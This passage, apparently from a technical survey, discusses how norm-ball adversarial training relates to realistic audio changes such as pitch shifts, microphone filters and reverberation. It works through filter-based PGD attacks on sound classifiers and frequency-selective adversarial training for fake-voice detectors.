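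Labels can also be unreliable before any change is made, because many test suites perturb public recordings whose reference transcripts contain mistakes. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) found that top-scoring speech recognisers often reproduced such mistakes instead of the words spoken, and that several models could still do so under added noise and reverberation. A good score on a perturbed public test may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the test.

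Salamon and Bello's results show that the same change can affect classes differently. They trained a small network on 8,732 clips of ten kinds of urban sound, along with copies stretched by factors between 0.81 and 1.23, shifted by up to 3.5 semitones, compressed in dynamic range or mixed with street and park noise. Using all the augmentations together raised average accuracy from 73% to 79%. Pitch-shifting was the only augmentation that harmed no class. Background noise and dynamic-range compression both made the network worse at recognising air conditioners, and only half of the classes did best with all the augmentations combined.

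Salamon and Bello's explanation is that an air conditioner makes a steady hum, often already in the background, which added noise can mask. A gunshot still stands out at the same mixing weight. The augmented recordings of air conditioners kept their label even where the hum may have become inaudible. Salamon and Bello proposed choosing augmentations separately for each class. Robustness tests have the same problem, because a noise level that is fair for gunshots may leave nothing to recognise in a recording of an air conditioner.

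## How far realistic changes lie outside a norm ball

Many changes that keep a sound's label are very large when measured by the l2 norm. The relative distance r, which is the norm of the change divided by the norm of the recording, makes them comparable:

$$r = \frac{\|y-x\|_2}{\|x\|_2}, \qquad \mathrm{SNR} = -20\log_{10} r.$$

An attack on fake-voice detectors, discussed below, had an SNR of 58.4 dB, or a relative distance of about 0.0012. Most everyday changes are at least 80 times as large.

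### Worked distances

Noise at an SNR of 20 dB has a relative distance of 0.1 by definition. A gain g moves the recording by a relative distance of |g − 1|, so an increase of 1 dB, which multiplies every sample by 1.122, moves it by 0.122. Few listeners would notice this increase, although it moves the recording as far as noise at an SNR of 18.3 dB.

For a steady tone of frequency f, a delay of τ seconds gives

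$$r = 2\,|\sin(\pi f \tau)|.$$

At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, one sample lasts a sixteenth of a cycle of a 1 kHz tone, so delaying the tone by one sample changes it by 2 sin(π/16) = 0.39 times its L2 norm. For a 4 kHz tone, the same delay makes a change of 1.41 times the norm.

Pitch-shifting changes the waveform even more. If two equally loud tones start together and differ by Δ hertz, their relative distance after T seconds is approximately

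$$r \approx \sqrt{2\left(1-\frac{\sin(2\pi\Delta T)}{2\pi\Delta T}\right)}.$$

Raising a 440 Hz tone by one semitone takes it to 466.2 Hz. Over one second, the two waves go in and out of phase about 26 times, so the in-phase and out-of-phase stretches nearly cancel and r is close to √2. Even for a 10-millisecond burst, r is about 0.89.

| Change | Relative distance | SNR | Multiple of the attack's distance |
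|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on fake-voice detectors | 0.0012 | 58.4 dB | 1 |
| Added noise | 0.1 | 20 dB | 83 |
| Gain of 1 dB | 0.122 | 18.3 dB | 100 |
| One-sample delay of a 1 kHz tone | 0.39 | 8.2 dB | 320 |
| Replacement by silence | 1 | 0 dB | 830 |
| One-semitone shift of a 440 Hz tone | 1.41 | −3 dB | 1,200 |
| Reversed polarity (every sample changes sign) | 2 | −6 dB | 1,700 |

The order of the rows has little to do with how different the changes sound. A recording with reversed polarity normally sounds identical to the original, yet it is twice as far from the original as silence is.

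The distance also stops growing after a very small rise in pitch. Over one second, a shift of half a hertz, or 0.02 semitones, moves the 440 Hz tone a distance of √2, the same distance as a shift of a full octave. The largest shift that stays within the attack's distance is about 0.00001 semitones, far below the 0.01 semitones that listeners can detect under good conditions.

Other attacks are louder. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (2019) lists examples with SNRs from 27 to 34 dB, including a siren that a network labelled as an air conditioner. The semitone shift is still 30 to 70 times as far from the original recording as these examples are, although noise at 20 dB is only two to five times as far. Certified radii tend to be smaller. The 84 dB that Park and colleagues obtained on keywords corresponds to a relative distance of 0.00006.

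### Why a larger ball does not help

A ball with a relative radius of √2 would include the semitone shift, but it would also include sounds that need a different label. For example, equally loud recordings of "stop" and "go" lie √2 apart if they are uncorrelated, as unrelated waveforms roughly are. A ball of that radius around "stop" therefore contains "go", every quieter copy of "go", and silence. Adversarial training over this ball would require the classifier to label all of them "stop".

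The requirements conflict even earlier. Once the relative radius exceeds 0.71 (an SNR of 3 dB), the balls around "stop" and "go" overlap. An equal mixture of the two words lies in both balls, and no classifier can give it both labels.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes to handwritten digits that alter the digit a person sees but not the network's answer. One network was proven to keep the correct label on 87% of test images under any l-infinity perturbation of up to 0.4 (black and white differ by 1). The researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, and for 88% of these, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. The network agreed with the judges on only 12% of the edited images. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label for images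 that people now read as another digit.

Tramèr and colleagues also allow for inputs that no longer belong to any class. Networks can be confident about such inputs even without training on large norm balls. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), perturbations as large as the image turned objects into coloured noise, yet the attacked network still gave the original label with nearly 100% confidence. Training on a very large ball would reward this behaviour.

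Shrinking the ball avoids these errors but excludes the harmless changes again, because the norm ranks some harmless changes as larger than some harmful ones. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure without such mistakes is as hard as solving the classification task, since a perfect measure would let anyone label a new input by its nearest labelled neighbour.

A less ambitious remedy is to let the permitted size depend on direction. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, score a perturbation δ by

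$$\max_{u}\ \frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{g(x,u)},$$

where u runs over the directions in which the true label eventually changes, and g is the distance from x to that point. In practice, they estimate the directions from training examples with other labels. On photographs, the score separates noise, blur and compression from changes of the same norm that alter the object.

On raw waveforms, this score would still handle pitch shifts poorly. Suppose "stop", its pitch-shifted copy and all recordings of other words are equally loud and uncorrelated. The pitch shift then scores half as much as replacing "stop" with "go", which is an improvement on the norm, but it scores the same as deleting the recording. Both changes remove the original waveform, and the waveform that the pitch shift adds doesn't affect the score because it is uncorrelated with the recordings of other words.

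### One parameter against thousands of dimensions

The ball is too small to contain pitch and speed changes, but it does contain a vast number of perturbations that rarely or never occur in practice. Pitch-shifting has a single parameter, so the pitch-shifted versions of a recording form a curve, while the ball around a one-second clip has 16,000 dimensions. A random perturbation from the ball typically has less than 1% of its norm along the curve's tangent at the original recording. PGD uses the loss to choose its direction, but nothing in the objective steers it towards the curve.

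The curve also bends sharply. Over one second, the samples of two sine tones that differ by half a hertz are uncorrelated, which makes the tones perpendicular as vectors. A tone that rises by an octave from 440 Hz therefore passes through about 880 mutually perpendicular directions. Learning to be robust to small steps at the start of the curve teaches a network little about the rest of it.

Evidence from images also suggests that natural variation has few dimensions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared photographs of each class with the inputs that a network confidently assigns to that class. They found these inputs by adjusting random noise until the network's confidence exceeded 90%. For small images of 3,072 numbers, an estimate based on the distances between neighbouring samples gave about 20 dimensions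 for the photographs and at least 500 for the inputs the network assigns to the class. An estimate based on the samples' overall spread gave about 10 and 3,060, respectively.

The second estimate can exaggerate the number of independent causes. For example, it would give hundreds of dimensions for the octave-long curve, which has only one parameter. But the gap in dimension between photographs and network classes is large by either estimate. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes were more robust to norm-bounded attacks, though even the most robust networks had classes far from the photographs in dimension.

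The worst case is easy to search for when a change has a single parameter, such as pitch shift. Testing every tenth of a semitone from two semitones down to two semitones up takes 41 runs of the network, but no such list could cover the norm ball. Choosing the right family of changes beforehand is harder, because training on pitch shifts does not by itself prepare a network for echoes.

### What a log-mel spectrogram changes

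Many classifiers never receive the waveform, so distances between spectrograms may matter more. A spectrogram discards phase, so reversing the waveform's polarity leaves it unchanged. Andén and Mallat (2013), in *Deep Scattering Spectrum*, note that a delay much shorter than the analysis window also has almost no effect. With the keyword settings described earlier, a one-sample delay is 1/400 of a window, but a 100-millisecond delay moves the whole pattern by ten columns.

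A small change of speed or pitch can move a spectrogram a large distance. Andén and Mallat analyse a recording slowed by a small fraction ε, which lowers a component at frequency ω by εω, so the high harmonics of a voice or an instrument move furthest. Once a harmonic has moved by more than its own width, it no longer overlaps with its old position, and the distance between the two spectrograms is large.

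Mel bands reduce this effect because they get wider as frequency rises. At high frequencies, a band at ω is about ω/Q wide, where Q is roughly the number of bands per octave, so the shift is about εQ bands. In the 64-band keyword spectrogram, bands near 4 kHz are about 182 Hz apart. A 1% speed change moves a component there by 40 Hz, or a fifth of a band, so the old and new patterns largely overlap. A semitone moves it by 238 Hz, or 1.3 bands, which removes most of the overlap. At 440 Hz, the bands are 44 Hz apart and a semitone moves a component by 0.6 of a band. The mel scale therefore reduces the distance for tiny pitch shifts, but much less for the larger shifts used in robustness tests.

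It does not help with tempo either. Time-stretching a clip to 1.1 times its length moves a consonant at 0.8 seconds to 0.88 seconds, eight columns to the right. The interior of a long vowel hardly changes, but every later onset shifts.

Noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB and a gain of 1 dB change the waveform by almost the same amount, but they affect a log spectrogram differently. The noise can swamp the quiet cells, while the gain barely changes any cell.

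Turian and Henry (2020), in *I'm Sorry for Your Loss*, tested how well such distances follow pitch. They generated a target tone, a second tone at another pitch, and a third tone further from the target in the same direction. A useful distance should rate the second tone as closer. Over 1,000 trials, guessing would be right half the time:

| Distance computed on | Third tone 0.3 semitones further | Third tone 6 semitones further |
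|---|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram | 48% | 58% |
| Logarithmic spectrogram | 54% | 68% |
| Spectrograms with six window lengths | 91% | 98% |

Turian and Henry attribute the poor results to the norm comparing spectrograms cell by cell. Two tones in separate cells are equally different whether the cells are close or far apart. The combination of six window lengths does better, probably because the short windows blur each tone over a wide range of frequencies. The experiment suggests that a norm ball around a mel spectrogram describes similar pitches poorly. It does not show that a classifier will fail on pitch-shifted speech, because it tested only pure tones and fixed distances, and a network can learn to compare neighbouring bands.

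### Setting the radius by signal-to-noise ratio

Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Audio Classifiers*, argue that SNR is a more natural limit for audio attacks than a fixed norm. Converting SNR to an l2 radius lets them control the quality of the attacked audio directly and compare attacks that use different norms.

Lu and colleagues then trained networks against APGD, a stronger version of PGD that adapts its step size during the search. The networks resisted adversarial attacks without losing accuracy on clean audio, whereas Alfonso Sallo and colleagues had found clear losses of accuracy with one-step FGSM training. A stronger search usually makes training harder, so the difference may be due more to the size of the permitted perturbations or to the networks than to APGD itself. Lu and colleagues also combined adversarial training with an adapted form of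 CutMix, an augmentation that cuts and mixes two clips, which further improved robustness on UrbanSound8K, the dataset of urban sounds that Salamon and Bello had used.

An SNR limit still confines changes to an l2 ball around each recording. A 20 dB limit excludes a 1 dB gain change, and no limit above 0 dB includes the semitone shift.

### Transfer between perturbation types in images

Experiments are needed to determine whether training inside a small norm ball improves robustness outside it. Image researchers began to test this systematically in 2019. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks against five types of attack and tested each network against all five. One type, elastic deformation, moves pixels instead of changing their values, much as a change of tempo moves sounds in time. Training against strong elastic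 deformations improved robustness to them but reduced robustness to the other four types.

Later that year, the group used six attacks that the networks had not met in training, among them elastic deformation, worst-case fog and worst-case snow. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), a score of 100 means accuracy equal to that of the best networks trained directly against an attack. The results for l-infinity training depended on its radius, given here in steps of pixel brightness out of 255:

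| Training radius | Accuracy on clean images | Score against l-infinity attacks | Average score against the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Robustness transferred up to a radius of about 4 to 8. Beyond that, further gains against l-infinity attacks came with losses against the other attacks.

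*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that, in one simple task, there is an unavoidable trade-off between resisting small l-infinity changes and resisting small translations. Each input is a grid with one highly informative cell and many weakly informative ones. A classifier that relies on the highly informative cell can resist small l-infinity changes, but it fails if a small translation moves that cell. It can resist translation by ignoring all the places where the cell might land, but then it must rely on the weakly informative cells, which l-infinity noise easily overwhelms. A spectral peak that moves between mel bands presents a similar problem, although real networks can combine many more cues than the classifiers in the proof.

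Early findings conflicted on whether l-infinity defences help against ordinary corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one such defence helped, but *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that l-infinity training can strongly reduce robustness, especially to fog and changes of contrast.

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, traced much of the disagreement to the training radius. An ordinary network classified 74.5% of small corrupted photographs correctly. Adversarial training with an l-infinity radius of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, while the usual radius of 8/255 lowered it to 73.8%. Training in an l2 ball raised it to 83.4%, even though the corruptions were about ten times as large as the ball's radius. Kireev and colleagues suggest that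 moving the nearest errors further away also moves the average error further away, so random corruptions do less harm. A tailored attack just outside the ball still succeeds.

On larger photographs in 100 classes, however, l2 training raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%. Random noise applied to half of the training images raised it to 55.2%, although noise was also among the test corruptions. Every method in the basic comparison made images with fog or contrast changes harder to classify. The corruptions were also only about ten times as large as the training radius, which is a modest gap by audio standards. Noise at 20 dB is less than ten times as far from the original recording as a 34 dB attack, but the semitone shift is about 70 times as far as that attack and 1,200 times as far as one at 58.4 dB.

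More recent work suggests that the starting network matters too, and that two networks trained on the same norm ball can differ considerably in how well they cope with changes outside it. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 1,440 ways of adapting pretrained image networks with l-infinity adversarial training, and tests them on l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks and 11 common corruptions. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled collections often did best across these tests, ahead of the more popular transformers.

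## Searching for the worst recording channel: filter attacks on sound classifiers

Microphones, loudspeakers and walls strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, usually without changing what a listener would call the sound. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, search for the filter that most harms a given classifier. They bound the norm of the filter, whereas ordinary adversarial training bounds the norm of an added signal. Their filter has one number per mel band, 64 or 128 in all, while a signal added to a one-second clip has 16,000.

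### Channel effects before adversarial filters

Engineers call the combined influence of distance, room and microphone a channel effect. In *A Study on Robustness to Perturbations for Representations of Environmental Sound*, Srivastava, Wu and colleagues (2022) simulated channel effects on recordings of city sounds. They used two pretrained networks, YAMNet and OpenL3, to turn each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. They trained a simple classifier on embeddings of unaltered recordings and tested it on embeddings of altered recordings.

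High-pass and low-pass filters did more harm than reverberation or gains of 3 to 30 dB. Srivastava and colleagues were not surprised, because the filters remove information that the other two changes mostly leave in place. They were more surprised by how strongly low-pass filters affected OpenL3. OpenL3 learned from videos by matching sound to pictures, and they suspect that it learned to associate missing high frequencies with the visual flaws of heavily compressed video.

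A short sweep of cut-off frequencies finds the worst high-pass or low-pass filter, but a filter whose gain can vary separately in each band needs a guided search. O'Reilly, Awasthi and colleagues (2021) used gradient descent to tune an adaptive filter against a network, and their altered sounds worked when played over the air. Their work came before the study by Dettmer and colleagues, who believe that theirs is the first on such attacks.

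### One gain for each mel band

Suppose that a spectrogram x has N mel bands and T columns. The filter is a vector h with N elements, and it multiplies every cell in band i by the same number:

$$x'_{ij} = h_i\,x_{ij}.$$

The identity filter h⁰, in which every element is 1, changes nothing. The permitted filters form an l-infinity ball around it:

$$S_\varepsilon = \{h : \|h - h^0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}.$$

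The search starts at the identity filter and repeats a modified PGD step:

$$h_i^{t} = \mathrm{clip}_{[1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon]}\left(h_i^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\frac{\partial L(\theta, x^{t-1}, y)}{\partial x^{t-1}_{ij}}\right).$$

Here xᵗ is the original spectrogram multiplied by the current filter. The search stops when the classifier gives a wrong label or the steps run out.

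The attack differs from ordinary PGD mainly in that it sums the gradients over time. Suppose a band has gradients of +0.5, −0.2 and +0.1 in three columns. Ordinary PGD on the spectrogram would raise the first and third cells and lower the second. The filter must apply the same gain to all three, so the program adds the gradients, gets +0.4 and raises the band's gain by α. If the sum stays positive, the gain rises to 1 + ε and remains there.

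The same epsilon corresponds to a different number of decibels depending on whether it applies to power or amplitude. The usual input stage of PaSST, one of the two networks in the study, computes power, according to a copy of its code in the open-source package bacpipe.

| Epsilon | Range of each gain | If h multiplies power | If h multiplies amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | −0.5 to +0.4 dB | −0.9 to +0.8 dB |
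| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −3.0 to +1.8 dB | −6.0 to +3.5 dB |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | Silence to +3.0 dB | Silence to +6.0 dB |

These gains are modest, but they move the waveform far outside the usual norm balls. If h multiplies power and leaves the phase of each frequency unchanged, an epsilon of 0.1 can move a recording by 5% of its norm, about 40 times as far as the 58.4 dB attack on fake-voice detectors.

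### How well the search worked

PaSST is a transformer that skips random patches of the spectrogram during training. CNN14 is a convolutional network from *PANNs* (2019). Dettmer and colleagues started with versions of both that other researchers had pretrained on AudioSet, a large collection of YouTube clips. They trained each network further on ESC-50 (environmental sounds), Speech Commands (spoken words) and NSynth (305,979 notes from musical instruments), with five random seeds per dataset. The training already included random gain changes, mixtures of clips, and SpecAugment, which blanks out random frequency bands and stretches of time.

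All the networks were nevertheless highly vulnerable, even at small values of epsilon. The attacks succeeded most often on ESC-50, perhaps because it had only 1,200 training clips.

Dettmer and colleagues also drew filters at random from the same ball. PGD lowered accuracy significantly more than this random search in five of the six combinations of network and dataset. The exception was CNN14 on NSynth, where the summed gradients gave no demonstrable advantage.

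At an epsilon of 1, the ball contains a filter that sets every band to zero. The network then receives the same input for every recording and gives them all the same label, which is correct for only 2% of ESC-50. Neither search found this filter reliably, so the true worst-case accuracies are lower than the measured ones. The largest values of epsilon are also unfair tests, because they allow filters that silence the recording, and no listener could then name the sound.

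### Training against the worst filter

Dettmer and colleagues then trained PaSST against the filter search, with one network for each epsilon from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. On all three datasets, these networks resisted filter PGD much better than the ordinary ones, even when trained with a very small epsilon. Accuracy declined when the attack's epsilon exceeded the one used in training. Larger training epsilons gave more protection against strong filters but slightly reduced accuracy on clean recordings. On the two larger datasets, training took up to ten times as long.

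The gains hold for this attack, but they may overstate the protection against filters in general. The same search produced both the training filters and the test filters, and it is known to miss the worst filter at an epsilon of 1. Dettmer and colleagues also did not train a network on filters drawn at random from the ball, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from searching for harmful filters and how much from training on any filters at all.

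### Linear or logarithmic energies

A real filter multiplies the energy in a band, which is addition on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the logarithms instead stretches the contrast between loud and quiet cells.

PaSST's usual input stage shows how large the difference is. It takes the natural logarithm of the power E, with a small constant to keep the result finite, and rescales it:

$$v = \frac{\ln(E + 0.00001) + 4.5}{5}.$$

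A silent cell has a value of −1.4, and a fairly loud one might have a value of 1. A true filter with a gain of 1.1 raises the loud cell by 0.4 dB and leaves the silent cell silent. Multiplying v by 1.1 instead raises the loud cell by 2.2 dB and lowers the silent cell by 3 dB, below the smallest value that any recording can produce.

The paper by Dettmer and colleagues can be read as applying the filter h to either the linear spectrum or the log-mel spectrogram. They justify their method by noting that multiplication in the frequency domain equals convolution in time, which is true only of the linear spectrum. But they define x, which h multiplies, as the network's input, and both networks take log-mel spectrograms, so taken literally, h multiplies logarithms.

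The update formula fits a true filter better. If h multiplies energy and the network receives the logarithm, a change in the gain moves all cells of the band by the same amount, and the plain sum of the gradients has the correct sign. If h multiplies the logarithms, the chain rule requires the program to weight each gradient by the value of its cell:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = \sum_{j} x_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_{ij}}.$$

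Quiet cells have negative values, which reverse the sign of their terms, so the plain sum could push the gain in the wrong direction. The choice between applying a true filter and multiplying the logarithms also affects how alarming the results are. With a true filter, an epsilon of 0.1 means that changes of less than half a decibel are enough to cause errors. Multiplying the logarithms allows changes several times as large at the same epsilon, and no microphone produces changes of that kind.

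### Do the filters resemble microphones?

*Influence of recording instrumentation on measurements of voice in sentence contexts* (Awan, Bensoussan and colleagues, 2025) describes the microphones of several phones and tablets. An iPhone 13 and a Google Pixel 6 both boosted frequencies around 2.5 kHz by 2 to 3 dB and had a second rise above 7 kHz. An iPad was fairly flat from 75 Hz to 10 kHz. *A Quantitative Evaluation of the Performance of the Low-Cost AudioMoth* reports that field recorders of the same model differed by up to 4 dB at individual frequencies, although imperfect measurements may explain some of these differences.

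The size of the adversarial gains is therefore plausible. If h multiplies power, a 3 dB difference between two parts of the spectrum fits inside the ball once epsilon reaches a third. The shape of the gains is less plausible, because real response curves rise and fall over broad regions, while the search doesn't require neighbouring bands to have similar gains. At an epsilon of 0.5, one band can be 4.8 dB louder than the next. In the 64-band keyword spectrogram described earlier, bands near 440 Hz are only 44 Hz apart. A filter that fine needs an impulse response of roughly 1/44 of a second, or 23 milliseconds, which is more like a set of early room reflections than the response of a phone's microphone.

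Classifiers may also be most vulnerable to changes in narrow frequency bands. According to *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (2026), altering a single frequency is often enough to change a classifier's output. A search that can set the gain of each band independently can exploit such weaknesses, but an ordinary microphone would seldom trigger them.

*FilterAugment* (Nam, Kim and Park, 2021) offers a smoother alternative for augmentation. The better of its two main versions divides the spectrum into three to six regions, draws a random level between −6 and +6 dB at each boundary, and interpolates between the levels. It adds the resulting curve to the log-mel spectrogram, which makes it a true filter. Nam and colleagues set a minimum width for each region because very narrow changes barely alter how a clip sounds. Their method improved a sound-detection score by 6.5%, compared with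 2.1% for blanking out bands. For future attacks, Dettmer and colleagues suggest similarly reducing the number of bands, and restricting the search to filters that model particular devices or rooms.

### What happens with real devices

Ryu, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *Microphone Conversion*, recorded 75 kinds of sound on several devices at once in an echo-free chamber. They trained a network only on the iPhone 14 recordings and tested it on six other devices. The F1 score, which balances missed sounds against false alarms and is 1 at best, fell from 0.982 on the iPhone to an average of 0.503. On a Galaxy tablet it was only 0.248. They then repeated the training with various augmentations:

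| Training on iPhone recordings with | Average F1 on the six other devices |
|---|---|
| SpecAugment | 0.445 |
| MixUp (blended pairs of clips) | 0.453 |
| No augmentation | 0.503 |
| Pitch-shifting | 0.531 |
| Reverberation | 0.702 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.705 |
| FilterAugment | 0.792 |
| Freq-MixStyle (exchanged frequency statistics) | 0.855 |
| Conversion to the sound of the other devices | 0.907 |

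The scores varied widely between devices, so small differences in the table mean little. But random filters gave a great deal of protection against a change of device, while SpecAugment and clip mixing, which Dettmer and colleagues used for their ordinary networks, gave none.

Measured response curves may not always be necessary. In a follow-up, *Unified Microphone Conversion*, Ryu, Oh and colleagues (2024) trained a converter that takes a response curve as an input. With the iPhone as the training device, random interpolated curves and measured curves both gave an average F1 of about 0.93 on the other devices. With an LG laptop as the training device, the random curves gave 0.77 and the measured ones 0.86.

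The iPhone experiment is a harsh case because its network was trained on recordings from only one microphone. Morocutti, Schmid and colleagues (2023), in *Device-Robust Acoustic Scene Classification via Impulse Response Augmentation*, tested networks that identify places such as parks and trams from ten-second clips. A convolutional network without pretraining fell from 81.9% accuracy on the main device to 61.3% on three simulated devices that were not used in training. PaSST, which was pretrained on AudioSet, fell only from 80.1% to 74.3%, and Morocutti and colleagues attribute this smaller drop to the variety of microphones in AudioSet. Applying the measured responses of 66 microphones to the training clips raised accuracy on the unfamiliar devices to 65.6% for the convolutional network, but only to 75.0% for PaSST.

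PaSST is thus fairly robust to an unfamiliar microphone but highly vulnerable to filter PGD. This is possible because a few simulated devices sample typical filters, while PGD searches for exceptional ones. The microphone result is more relevant to someone who only wants a classifier to work on customers' phones.

A worst case can also come from real devices. In *Towards Microphone-Invariant Speech Representations for Transformer-Based Voice Disorder Detection*, Ewert, Putze and colleagues (2026) applied the measured responses of 20 smartphones to recordings of healthy and disordered voices. For one of their detectors, recall averaged over the two classes was 84.0% on the original recordings and 81.3% across the phones. It fell to 71.5% on the worst phone, a Moto G9 that strongly weakens frequencies between 0.5 and 2 kHz. Because they tested all 20 phones, this is the exact worst case for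 the set, and finding it required no gradients.

Ewert and colleagues reduced the loss by training the network to give similar embeddings to a recording and its phone-filtered copy. This raised recall on the Moto G9 by about 7 points, even when that phone was left out of training. On unfamiliar phones, the method recovered nearly twice as much of the loss as ordinary augmentation with the same devices.

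### Rooms, pitch and speed

Dettmer and colleagues tested their adversarially trained networks only on clean recordings and the filter attack, so it is unknown whether the training helps with reverberation or changes of pitch or speed. There is little reason to assume it does, because their filter multiplies each band by its own constant throughout the clip. In general, no choice of h can imitate changes that move energy to other columns or bands.

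Some research on rooms uses the word "adversarial" for a different method. *Room Acoustic Adversarial Neural Network for Robust Sound Event Classification* (Upadhyaya, Buyens and colleagues, 2024) attaches a second network to the classifier's internal features to estimate a property of the room, such as the ratio of the energy in the first 25 milliseconds to the energy that arrives later. Training adjusts the features so that they still predict the sound's label but make the room hard to estimate. The method is adversarial because it trains the features against the room estimator, but it does not search for a harmful room.

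Training used simulated and real room responses, and the test included harder rooms. In the hardest rooms, where the direct sound was 12 to 15 dB weaker than the reverberation, the method raised the F1 score by 1.54 points over a classifier trained on the same rooms without the second network. The improvement is modest, partly because the ordinary classifier lost only about 4 points between the easiest and the hardest rooms.

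### Worst-case filters against worst-case noise

*Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* includes comparisons with training on random filters and training against added noise, which the study by Dettmer and colleagues lacks. The filters act directly on the waveform. The attacker learns one filter of 257 or 1,025 samples and applies it to all the fake recordings. The defence keeps a bank of eight filters, limits their total energy instead of the gain in each band, and updates them with the same backward pass that trains the detector. An epoch takes 6.9 minutes, compared with 6.7 for random filters, so searching for bad filters does not have to make training ten times slower.

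The average equal error rates over five training runs were as follows:

| Test | Standard detector | Random filters | Worst-case filters | Worst-case added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world speech under filter attack | 37.2% | 36.7% | 27.8% | 44.9% |
| Real-world speech, no attack | 11.0% | 13.2% | 13.1% | 11.5% |
| Phone and internet calls | 1.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Unfamiliar codecs | 1.1% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

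The advantage over random filters is the best-supported result. In a ten-run test whose design was fixed in advance, worst-case filters gave an error of 28.7% under attack, compared with 36.7% for random filters. An earlier test of the same kind found no advantage, but it averaged the error under attack with the error under other conditions.

On real-world speech, training against added noise made the detector worse under filter attack than no adversarial training. On speech from the same collection as the training data, it lowered the error under attack from 14.0% to 6.4%. The noise training used one-step perturbations and a single untuned setting, so a stronger version might do better. Robustness to worst-case filters did not carry over to phone lines or codecs, where errors rose slightly.

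A further experiment casts some doubt on how much the filter training itself contributes. Developers usually save a network at several points during training and keep the version with the lowest error on a validation set. When that set contained fakes from unfamiliar speech generators, the version with the lowest error came from much earlier in training, and the standard detector's error under filter attack fell from 47.4% to 18.3%. The detector trained on worst-case filters, selected the same way, had an error of 19.5% under attack and twice the standard detector's error on unfiltered speech. These figures come from three runs on validation data, and the same collection was used to select the versions and to measure their error.

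## Adversarial training of a fake-voice detector: whole waveform against high frequencies

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Hear You*, tested whether training in a norm ball around the waveform helps a fake-voice detector cope with realistic corruptions. They trained one version with random augmentation alone, a second with augmentation and adversarial training on the waveform, and a third with augmentation and adversarial training on high frequencies only. They compared these versions with the plain detector on clean speech, under 24 corruptions and under attack. The waveform version scored below augmentation alone in all of these tests, and the high-frequency version scored highest.

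### The data and the detector

Zhang and colleagues considered the existing collections of fake speech too small, too uniform and out of date, so they built their own, DeepFakeVox-HQ. Its training set contains about 690,000 genuine and 640,000 fake recordings. Seven recent text-to-speech systems, including XTTS-v2 and ElevenLabs, produced much of the fake speech, and older collections supplied the rest. The test set has about 6,000 recordings, half of them fake. The experiments use fakes from seven sources missing from the training data, such as commercial voice services and clips from YouTube and X, so even the clean test includes a distribution shift.

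The detector, RawNet3, takes the waveform as input. A first layer of adjustable filters turns the samples into something like a spectrogram, which three blocks of layers then use to classify the recording as genuine or fake. After training on DeepFakeVox-HQ without augmentation, RawNet3 recognised 96.1% of the genuine test recordings but only 75.9% of the fakes.

To find out which frequencies matter, Zhang and colleagues applied high-pass filters with increasingly high cut-offs to the test recordings. Accuracy did not fall markedly until the cut-off reached about 4 kHz for genuine speech and about 6 kHz for fakes. The detector could therefore classify recordings without the band that carries most of a telephone conversation. Zhang and colleagues call the high-frequency features imperceptible, which is too strong, since people easily hear the hiss of an "s" between 4 and 8 kHz. The traces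 that a speech synthesiser leaves there may still be too faint to notice.

The filter test shows that the detector can work from the high band alone, but not that it needs that band. Two other results suggest that it does. Low-pass filtering was among the most harmful corruptions, and an attack on the 6–8 kHz band alone cut accuracy on fakes from 75.9% to 12.3%.

### Perturbing only the 4–8 kHz band

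Removing the vulnerable band with a low-pass filter would be simpler than protecting it. According to Zhang and colleagues, however, the low frequencies do not contain enough information to train a good detector. Their method, frequency-selective adversarial training, keeps the high frequencies and confines the search for harmful perturbations to them:

1. A Fourier transform of short, overlapping windows gives a magnitude |X| and a phase φ for each window and frequency.
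2. A mask D is 1 for frequencies from 4 to 8 kHz and 0 elsewhere. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, a transform of 512 points has bins 31.25 Hz apart, so bins 128 to 256 would be open to attack.
3. PGD looks for the change δ to the open magnitudes that most raises the detector's loss.
4. An inverse transform combines the changed magnitudes with the original phases into a new waveform x′.
5. The detector trains on both the original and the perturbed recording.

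In formulas, with the search written for the magnitudes, the method is

$$x' = \mathrm{ISTFT}\left((|X| + D\delta)\,e^{i\varphi}\right),$$

$$\delta^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\left(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,D\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x', y)\right),$$

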